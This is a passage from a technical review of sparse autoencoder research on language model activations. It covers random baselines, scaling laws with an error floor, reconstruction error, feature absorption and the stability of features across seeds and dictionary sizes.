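| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents still scored above 0.7.

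Large dictionaries probably explain much of this. A set of 160 random directions picked without regard to the vector would capture only about 7 percent of its squared length (160/2,304). But an autoencoder with a frozen decoder can learn which of its 73,728 directions to use for each vector, and it explained 43 percent of the variance even with directions spread evenly over the whole space. The 57 percent in the table comes from random directions drawn to match the variances and correlations of the activations. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will also correlate with sentiment or topic by chance.

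Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every score. The frozen decoder nearly matches the fully trained autoencoder in probing, 0.69 to 0.72, but does badly at editing. The decoder that could move a little matches it in editing but does badly at probing with five latents. The versions differ most clearly in reconstruction, where the fully trained autoencoder leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 43 percent for the frozen decoder.

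The team also ran significance tests across three layers from two language models. Full training was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing with one latent in 21, and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected. Shi and colleagues say the editing test is informative only at layer 12 of Gemma, because all versions scored close to 0.5 at the other two layers.

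#### How random the restricted decoder is

A cosine of 0.8 with a random direction leaves considerable room for learning. A unit vector can have a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and 0.6 along a new one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A latent could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn to detect the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the random directions, which rules out a close match between the feature and a latent but still allows a partial one.

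Results under tighter limits address part of this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a typical feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score with one latent was 0.64. Autoencoders whose decoders barely learn can therefore achieve much of the performance on these two tests.

Normal training may also rely on small adjustments at first. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of its training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. By the end of training, it explained 86 percent. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction could therefore conclude that the autoencoder had learned its features before most of its directions had moved far.

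A more demanding test does separate learned directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences where it had to work out which of two people receives something, then tried to change its answer by editing only a few latents. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did much worse than fully trained ones. Random directions can work well when an edit may change many latents, but limiting that number favours directions that match what the model uses.

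### Testing the metrics on known features

When random and trained autoencoders get similar scores, either the trained one has learned little or the metric fails to detect what it has learned. Researchers can distinguish these cases by using artificial data, for which they know the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found three. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them.

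They then varied the features' frequencies from about one vector in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the features while the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

The percentages understate the recovery for a typical vector. The most common 8 percent of features in this distribution account for about 55 percent of all activations, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. TopK therefore missed most of the features but few of those active on an average vector. The test was also harder than the situation usually assumed for language models. The sparse recovery formula with C = 2 gives a requirement of about 200 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, twice as many as the vectors had.

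Other metrics can fail the opposite way, giving low scores to correct features. Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin that used artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from 4,096 of the true directions, and it always gave the exact strength of each feature. On one measure of how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect dictionary.

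The automated interpretability score can also be insensitive to poor reconstruction. Heap and colleagues trained very small autoencoders on a Pythia model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and k = 4. Reconstruction was clearly worse than with their usual settings, but the interpretability scores were similar. The score tests whether a language model can describe when a latent fires, not whether the network under study uses the latent's direction or whether the dictionary as a whole accounts for the activations.

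### Steering with better labels

Sceptics also point to tests in which autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering Gemma models toward a chosen topic and for detecting topics in text. Prompting was the most reliable way to steer, with retraining close behind, and autoencoders lagged on both tasks.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark used poorly chosen latents. It had relied on existing labels, which language models had generated from texts that activate each latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and looked for latents that fired on most posts with a given tag and few other posts. They then discarded latents with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and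 tuned the intervention strength for each one.

With these changes, steering with autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a common method of retraining, but still worse than prompting. So part of the poor result in *AxBench* came from the labels and settings rather than the dictionaries. But the comparison doesn't address the random controls. Selecting the best 50 latents from a large dictionary might produce some good results even with frozen directions, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not test. They also found signs that steering works with both sparser and less sparse autoencoders, so successful steering is weak evidence for any particular number of active features.

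### Sparse circuits without a learned dictionary

The most direct way to show that an autoencoder didn't create the sparsity is to find sparsity without using an autoencoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small circuits, which are sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on one task, using the model's own neurons as the units.

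The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". The circuit consisted of the neurons with the largest estimated effects on the model's preference for the correct verb. It counted as sufficient if the preference survived when every other neuron was set to its average value. The reverse test set only the circuit's neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

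The model has roughly 459,000 neurons. About 200 passed both tests almost perfectly, counting a neuron twice if it appeared at two positions in the sentence. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller.

Earlier studies had found neurons to be a poor basis for circuits, and Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices. First, those studies used the output of each block of neurons, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' values. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the values before mixing. Second, many of the studies used a noisier method to estimate each unit's effect. Arora and colleagues instead estimated effects by replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, then checked the resulting circuits on the original model.

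The finding is evidence against the idea that a network looks sparse only when it is analyzed with an autoencoder. It also weakens the common argument that learned dictionaries are needed because neurons are too entangled to give small circuits.

But a small circuit is sparse in the sense that few neurons affect one choice, here between two forms of a verb, whereas approximate sparsity means that an activation vector can be rebuilt from few directions. The test sets the remaining neurons to their averages, not to zero, so a circuit of 200 neurons could exist even if every neuron were active on every token. The circuit's neurons may also have other functions. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text could belong to the circuit, and English sentences about parents and athletes would not reveal its response to Korean.

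## What autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Even the largest autoencoders leave out a substantial share of the activation vector. According to Shi and colleagues, the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained.

If the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct consists of rare features, as Olah's comparison with dark matter implies, wider dictionaries should gradually recover it. If that part has no sparse description, much of it should stay unreconstructed at any practical width.

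### A scaling law with a floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a single formula to their errors at convergence:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the autoencoder's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average vector, so L = 0.3 means that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct 30 percent of the variance.

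The first exponential is the part of the error that falls with width. The constant −0.50 sets its overall size. The two terms containing ln n make it fall as n to the power −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k), so extra width helps more when k is larger. In any dictionary of more than about 500 latents, this part of the error also falls as k grows, because the product term, −0.042 ln k ln n, outweighs the 0.26 ln k term.

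The second exponential doesn't contain n, so increasing the width at a given k doesn't reduce it. This irreducible loss falls very slowly as k rises.

At k = 32, the formula becomes 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199. Each tenfold increase in the width n reduces the first term by about 31 percent and leaves the constant 0.199 unchanged.

| Latents | Part that falls with width, k = 32 | Floor, k = 32 | Total, k = 32 | Total, k = 128 |
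|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The last row is an extrapolation to a dictionary about 60 times as wide as the widest one Gao and colleagues trained. They ran out of compute before their autoencoder with 16 million latents converged, so the values in the middle row are predictions for a fully trained one.

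### Slow declines that look like floors

Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor, since an arbitrarily wide autoencoder can reconstruct anything. They added one because the formula fitted substantially worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that some of the content could be as unstructured as Gaussian noise.

Autoencoders trained with k = 32 on noise, in the form of random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, had an error that fell with width n as n^(−0.04). For GPT-2 small activations, which also have 768 dimensions, the error fell as about n^(−0.26). A tenfold increase in width therefore removes about 9 percent of the error on noise and 45 percent of the error on GPT-2 small activations.

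The experiment shows that noise would look like a floor, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain noise. It also suggests that the floor isn't constant. If noise accounted for an error of 0.20 at one million latents, that error would fall to 0.15 at one billion with the same exponent.

A long tail of rare features could produce the same slow decline. If a network has far more than n features, a dictionary of the n most common ones misses a share of active features that falls roughly as n^(1−a), where a is the frequency exponent. With a = 1.04, the share falls as n^(−0.04), the same rate as for noise. If a network had one group of features whose frequencies fell steeply and another whose frequencies fell this slowly, the error curve would flatten even though every missing component was an ordinary feature. The shape of the curve alone is therefore not enough to tell noise from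 rare features.

### Newer estimates of the floor

Zaher and colleagues had enough dictionary widths to estimate a floor at six layers of the two Gemma 2 models. They compared the formula with three alternatives, including one that replaced the floor with a second, slower power law. The formula with a floor did best at five of the six layers and was close to the best at the other.

Including a floor, meaning error that remains at any width, changes the extrapolation considerably. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponent for width was 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor and 0.12 to 0.23 without one. With a floor, each tenfold increase in width removes about 60 percent of the error above the floor. Without one, each tenfold increase removes 24 to 41 percent of the whole error, so the predicted error keeps falling toward zero.

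Within each model, the floor was higher at layers where the activation vectors formed a more curved, higher-dimensional set. On synthetic surfaces, curvature alone explained 51 percent of the variation in error at the largest width, and the number of dimensions explained 23 percent. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Zaher and colleagues propose that a few active latents span only a flat space, which can't match a curved surface exactly.

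But the error caused by curvature can approach zero as the autoencoder gets wider. On the circle described earlier, m latents leave an error of about 3.3/m², which shrinks toward zero as m grows and the arcs get shorter. Shi and colleagues also say that curvature alone doesn't show that any error is permanent, and Zaher and colleagues don't settle what happens at infinite width. Curvature can still explain why the error is large at the widths researchers can train.

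Too little training can also flatten the curve. The Gemma Scope dictionaries with a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, but they needed about 60 billion if the requirement grows as n^0.65, as Gao and colleagues estimate. In some cases the error rose with width, which is inconsistent with every version of the scaling law. Zaher and colleagues excluded such points, but less obvious undertraining could still have raised their estimated floors.

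*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) separates the effects of width and data:

explained variance = 0.760 − (penalty for limited width) − (penalty for limited data)

The penalties for limited width and limited data both shrink towards zero as width and data grow. The best autoencoder explained 72 percent of the variance. In the fit, 4 of the missing 28 points come from limited width and data, and 24 come from the floor. This is evidence against undertraining as the main cause, although it relies on extrapolating from four dictionary sizes. The ceiling of 0.760 on explained variance also depends on the sparsity, the training objective, how the activations are normalised, the model and the layer, so it does not measure how much of the network lacks sparse structure.

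#### Variance in one direction

Error shares from different models are hard to compare, because a single direction can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the error outside the first principal component. If that component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

error in the rest ≈ total error / (1 − w)

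For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance, but a single direction accounts for nearly all of that variance, and they missed 33 percent of the rest. Across the models tested, autoencoders with k = 64 missed 12 to 33 percent of this remaining variance. The dictionaries had only four latents per dimension and were trained on only five million tokens of text, so these figures don't estimate the lowest error autoencoders could achieve.

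They also tried removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1 to 5 percent in the other models they tested. Dominant directions therefore distort the scores of many autoencoders, but in most models they account for little of the remaining error.

### The part of the error that a linear map predicts

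Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector itself. If a dictionary lacks certain features, their contributions end up in the error, and a linear map applied to the original activation vector may be able to recover them. They fitted a matrix B, plus a constant offset, to predict the error e from x, and split the error into two parts:

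e = Bx + (e − Bx)

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be split into a linear error, which a linear map B predicts from the activation vector x, and a nonlinear error, which is the remainder. B was fitted on 150,000 activation vectors and tested on 97,000 others, using published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The linear error accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, and for about half in a typical case. If B were only correcting for reconstructions that were too short, its predictions would have pointed along x, but their cosine with x was only about 0.5.

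At a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had less linear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of total variance across widths spanning more than a factor of ten. At four other layers, this share fell somewhat with width, but there were fewer autoencoders to compare. Engels and colleagues concluded that the features not yet learned are mostly in the linear error, and that the nonlinear error may consist of something else.

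A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear error. The first autoencoder's latents also scored about 5 points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

#### Missing features can look nonlinear

A linear map can't isolate missing features that share dimensions with learned ones. Suppose x = l + m, where the dictionary reconstructs l perfectly and misses m. Suppose also that l and m are uncorrelated, and that each is a sum of many features and has equal variance in every direction. If m holds a share q of the total variance, the best linear prediction of m is qx. This prediction is the linear error, with q² of the total variance, and the remainder of m is the nonlinear error, with q(1 − q).

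| Total error, q | Linear error, q² | Nonlinear error, q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

As q falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the linear error nearly halves while the nonlinear error hardly changes, even though the error consists entirely of missing features. The nonlinear error becomes small only when the dictionary is nearly complete.

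The small differences between the two new autoencoders don't rule this out either. In the example, the nonlinear error equals (1 − q)m − ql, which mixes the missing features with the learned ones. This error has more active components than m alone, so it should be harder for an autoencoder to encode.

Gemma doesn't fit this simple case exactly, because predictions of the form qx would have a cosine of 1 with x. The real error is larger in some directions than in others. But the example shows that a roughly constant nonlinear error is only weak evidence that the missing part has no sparse description.

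#### The same tokens stay difficult

Engels and colleagues also found that larger and smaller autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. They could predict each token's error in a larger autoencoder well by multiplying its squared error in a small one by a constant that was the same for every token.

If a token's error came from one or two missing features, adding latents for them would remove that error and leave other tokens' errors unchanged, so the errors of small and large autoencoders should match poorly. They match closely, which suggests that the reconstruction of each difficult token is missing many small contributions. These could come from dozens of rare features, from a dense component or from something else.

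#### Narrower training data

A more direct test for missing features is to train an autoencoder on text where features that are rare in general text are common. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same width, at every L0 they tried. The linear part of the error also shrank, so the remaining error was smaller and a larger share of it was nonlinear.

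This fits the idea that general-purpose dictionaries lack latents for specialised concepts. But exam questions are also much more uniform than ordinary text, which makes any structure easier to fit, even if it is dense or curved. The comparison therefore shows that much of the error on such text can be avoided without a larger dictionary, but it doesn't show that all of the improvement came from rare features.

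*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows theoretically that even an optimal dictionary can leave in its error a feature that varies widely while every latent is off. The paper also derives conditions relating an optimal dictionary to its errors. Autoencoders of several sizes, trained on web pages, violated these conditions on computer code, so their errors on code probably contain structure that a dictionary trained on code would learn.

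### A weak encoder or too few active latents

The dictionary might already contain the directions but the encoder might not use them well, which is the amortisation gap discussed earlier for one-pass encoders. Engels and colleagues tested this with gradient pursuit, which keeps the trained dictionary but chooses latents for each vector step by step, readjusting their strengths at each step. With the same number of active latents, total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

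Gao and colleagues kept the encoder's choice of latents and recalculated only their strengths. Reconstruction improved noticeably, but they could not tell from this whether the encoder had chosen the right latents.

Both experiments used dictionaries that were trained with a one-pass encoder, and a better encoder might have produced a different dictionary. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, change both the encoder and the dictionary. They prove that when two features have partly overlapping directions, no encoder based on a single weighted sum per latent can always compute the exact probability that a feature is present, because evidence for one feature has to count for less once an overlapping feature accounts for it.

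The BeFOND method updates its latents repeatedly for each vector instead of using an encoder. Ordinary training adjusts a rare feature's direction less often than a common one's, and BeFOND corrects for this. On Gemma 2 2B, it kept getting better at detecting concepts up to 524,000 latents, while competing designs largely levelled off. It needed about six million training tokens to match Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on eight billion.

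These results suggest that standard training is poor at finding rare features. They don't establish that BeFOND lowers the floor on reconstruction error, because concept detection can improve while reconstruction gets worse. Delisle and Tan describe work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which rescaling activations to equalise variance across directions had this effect.

#### What the floor's dependence on k implies

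Too small a k could also leave an error that extra width doesn't remove. If 100 equally strong, perpendicular features are active and k is 32, with each active latent representing one feature, the autoencoder misses 68 percent of the activation's squared length. A low k can also distort the dictionary, as it did in the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*.

The scaling law suggests that a modest increase in k would not be enough. Raising k from 32 to 128 active latents lowers the floor by only 11 percent, from 0.199 to 0.177. If the floor were the tail of a compressible list, with strengths falling as i^(−r) and r above 1, quadrupling k would lower it by more than 75 percent.

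If the remaining variance were instead spread evenly over perpendicular components, and each of the 96 extra latents removed one, every token would have about 860 of these components. A sum of that many weak components is hardly sparse, whether or not each one is an interpretable feature. This estimate is only rough because it depends on fitted floors that no autoencoder has reached.

The number of active features probably also varies between tokens. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens in a text are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that more features are active there. But using a fixed k for every token can't fully explain the reconstruction error, because the Gemma autoencoders whose nonlinear error hardly changed with width were JumpReLU autoencoders, which have no fixed k.

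### The cost to the network's predictions

The missing variance matters more if the network uses it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from their autoencoder with 16 million latents, the prediction error rose to that of a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder's loss recovered was still 98.2 percent, mainly because the baseline for that percentage replaces the activation vectors with zeros, which raises the prediction error far more. If the zeros raised the cross-entropy by 10, for example, the remaining 1.8 percent would be an increase of 0.18.

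As with the removal of the dense part, some of this damage may come from unfamiliar vectors rather than from lost information. Gurnee reported that reconstruction errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same length. Engels and colleagues note that follow-up work found no such gap when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. Reconstruction errors therefore seem about as harmful as other changes along directions in which activations commonly vary.

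The linear and nonlinear parts of the error reduce performance by similar amounts relative to their size. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, it restored roughly as much performance as its size would predict, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. This counts against treating the nonlinear part as noise that the network ignores.

Delisle and Tan reduced the damage to predictions by up to 44 percent by handling the dominant direction separately, with the same k and without a wider dictionary.

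### Results that would favour each explanation

Several causes could contribute to reconstruction error at once, so a useful experiment has to change one while holding the others fixed. Comparing autoencoders of different widths also requires training each one to convergence.

| Explanation for the missing part | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Latents added in a wider dictionary fire on rare, recognisable inputs and remove the error in their own directions on those inputs |
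| A low-rank dense component | A small linear bottleneck removes much of the error, and enlarging it further brings little improvement |
| Unstructured content | New autoencoders trained on the error do no better than on random vectors with the same variances and correlations |
| Curved features | Dictionaries made of blocks remove the error with the same number of stored directions and active coordinates |
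| A weak encoder | Iterative inference, used throughout training, lowers the estimated floor at the same n and k |
| Too small a k | The floor drops sharply once k passes a certain value that is still far below d |
| Too little training | The error keeps falling with more varied data at the same n and k |

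## Whether autoencoders of different sizes, seeds and data find the same features

If a network builds its activation vectors from one sparse dictionary, independently trained autoencoders should converge on it. To test this, researchers vary the autoencoder's size, random starting weights (the seed) or training text, and count how many latents reappear.

If different autoencoders found widely different features, that would be a serious problem for the view that activations combine a few features from one very large set. Finding the same features is weaker evidence for that view. Principal components are also the same every time they are computed from the same data, but that doesn't show that the network uses them as units.

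### Feature splitting and absorption

Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The latents in the larger autoencoders were each more specific than the original. This is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small autoencoder is replaced in a larger one by several latents with similar directions and narrower meanings. Not every new latent comes from splitting. The two larger autoencoders also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest autoencoder seemed related to earthquakes.

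Splitting can be harmless. For example, one Gemma Scope autoencoder has separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L", and together they cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice because a general latent seems to keep its meaning but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover.

In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues describe an example from Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fires on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" fires instead. Its direction has a component along the direction that a linear probe uses to detect an initial "s". This component is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so the component contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to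 name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the team removed the "s" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

A sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another, as "cat" implied "pet" in the earlier example. Let a be the direction of the general feature, "starts with s", and c the direction of the specific one, "short". Suppose the two are perpendicular, have length one and always occur at strength 1. The vector for "short" is then a + c, and an autoencoder can produce it with two latents or with one:

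a + c = 1 · a + 1 · c

a + c = √2 · (a + c)/√2

The two-latent version has a total activation of 2. The one-latent version uses a latent with the direction (a + c)/√2 and an activation of only 1.41. Both reconstruct the input exactly, and the latent for a can still fire alone on other words that begin with "s".

Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data in which the general feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the specific one on 5 percent. If each feature had its own latent, the average number of active latents per input and their average total activation would both be 0.30. The autoencoder instead learned absorption, which lowers these figures to 0.25 and 0.27. When the two features occurred independently, it learned a separate latent for each.

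In this example, absorption also lowers the general latent's firing rate from 25 to 20 percent. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can take over some of the general latent's inputs, so the general latent fires less often even though the feature is as common in the network as before. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than one trained on 500 million.

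### Different random seeds

Splitting and absorption occur when the dictionary's size or sparsity changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that partner in each. Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and the figure was 30 percent for autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

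Cosines of 0.7 don't arise by chance in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, and no pair of latents reached the threshold. But when two directions have a cosine of 0.7, projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length. In the absorption example, the latent with direction (a + c)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with c, so it would count as a match for a latent that represents "short" alone.

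With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single autoencoder therefore misses many interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed, so comparisons within that suite may overstate agreement.

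In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other 95. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of the other runs or almost none, so the team called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

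They then compared several designs at the same dictionary size, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
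| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The autoencoders in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance, but TopK has three times as many unstable latents as JumpReLU. Much of the disagreement between seeds therefore comes from the training method rather than the network. Paulo and Belrose had also found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and less agreement as dictionaries got wider or k rose.

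Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds, so stability can distinguish trained networks from random ones even where interpretability scores do not. The result is also evidence against the idea that autoencoders would agree regardless of the data they were trained on.

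### Different dictionary sizes

Peng and colleagues tested whether latents persist as dictionaries grow. Their recovery principle predicts this for the most common features. They used two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so the latents represent properties of texts, such as being about food or John Coltrane. Peng and colleagues left experiments on the per-token activation vectors of language models for future work.

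They trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, doubling the number of latents each time. k was 32 in the smallest four dictionaries, 64 in the next three and 128 in the largest two. For each pair of dictionaries, they found the largest set of one-to-one matches with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron.

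Peng and colleagues also varied the seed and k for three of the Gemini dictionaries.

| Latents | k | Matched in a second seed | Persistent | Persistent after retraining with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 59% | 43% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 73% | 59% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

In the smallest dictionary, nearly all latents reappear with a new seed, but only 59 percent have a match in every larger dictionary. This is what one would expect if a small dictionary has to mix several features in each latent, so a latent that is stable across seeds may still be a mixture.

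With 32,768 latents, the two percentages are much closer, so most of the latents that fail to persist could do so because of the seed rather than the change in size. This dictionary also had only two larger ones to match, while the 4,096-latent dictionary had five. Although the persistent share fell, the number of persistent latents rose from about 3,000 to 16,000 as the dictionary became eight times as wide.

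#### What matching directions can miss

High persistence by direction would also occur if autoencoders tiled feature manifolds. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with seven evenly spaced latents and a larger one covers it with 24. Each of the seven is within 7.5 degrees of a latent in the larger dictionary, a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. All seven would count as persistent, although each latent in the larger dictionary covers less than a third of the range covered by a latent in the smaller one.

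Comparing when latents fire is a better test. If the narrower latent fires on 7/24 of the inputs that activate the wider one, and on no others, the correlation between their on-off responses is about √(7/24), or 0.54. That is below 0.7, the threshold Peng and colleagues also used for correlations between activations. By this measure, 60 percent of the 4,096 latents were persistent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron. These figures are stronger evidence against continual subdivision than the figures for directions, but they don't rule out coarser splitting, because a latent could lose up to about half of its activations and still pass.

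Peng and colleagues also found the predicted difference between autoencoders and K-means. All the K-means clusters shrank as their number grew, whereas larger autoencoders kept a similar number of latents that often fired strongly and added a long tail of rarer ones. But k also quadrupled between the smallest and largest dictionaries, which allowed more activations in total.

### Different training text

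Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of datasets. Two mixtures separated sources based on Wikipedia from the rest, two divided the sources at random, and the fifth contained all of them. Between any two mixtures, 26 to 59 percent of latents had a match, compared with at most 15 percent, and typically about 1 percent, of principal components.

Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat. When several components have similar variances, a small change in the data can rotate them into one another, so individual directions may fail to match even if together they span the same space. Some of the mixtures also shared datasets, which favours agreement. But changing only the seed removed 13 percent of matches at 4,096 latents and 46 percent at 32,768, so some of the disagreement between mixtures may not be due to differences in the text.

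Latents that were common in both mixtures were much more likely to match. Peng and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen matched latent is more common than a randomly chosen unmatched one. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93, where 0.5 would mean no relationship.

They also compared autoencoders trained on the two different embedding models. Directions in different models can't be compared, so they matched latents by their activations on the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each dictionary had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include specific topics such as trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. This agreement suggests that the matched latents aren't just peculiarities of one network, but the shared structure could come from the texts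 rather than from how both networks represent them.

### Parent latents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues used single words, labelled by their first letter and first two letters, to test their prediction about returning parent latents. The table below gives the share of words on which the Gemini latent for an initial "a" fired.

| Latents | k | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
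|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent for "a" nearly stopped activating on these words in the middle dictionary, where separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated instead. Each of their directions included a substantial part of the direction for "a", as absorption predicts. In the largest dictionary, the general latent activated on these words again. Its direction hardly changed across the dictionaries, so comparing directions alone would have missed the loss in the middle one.

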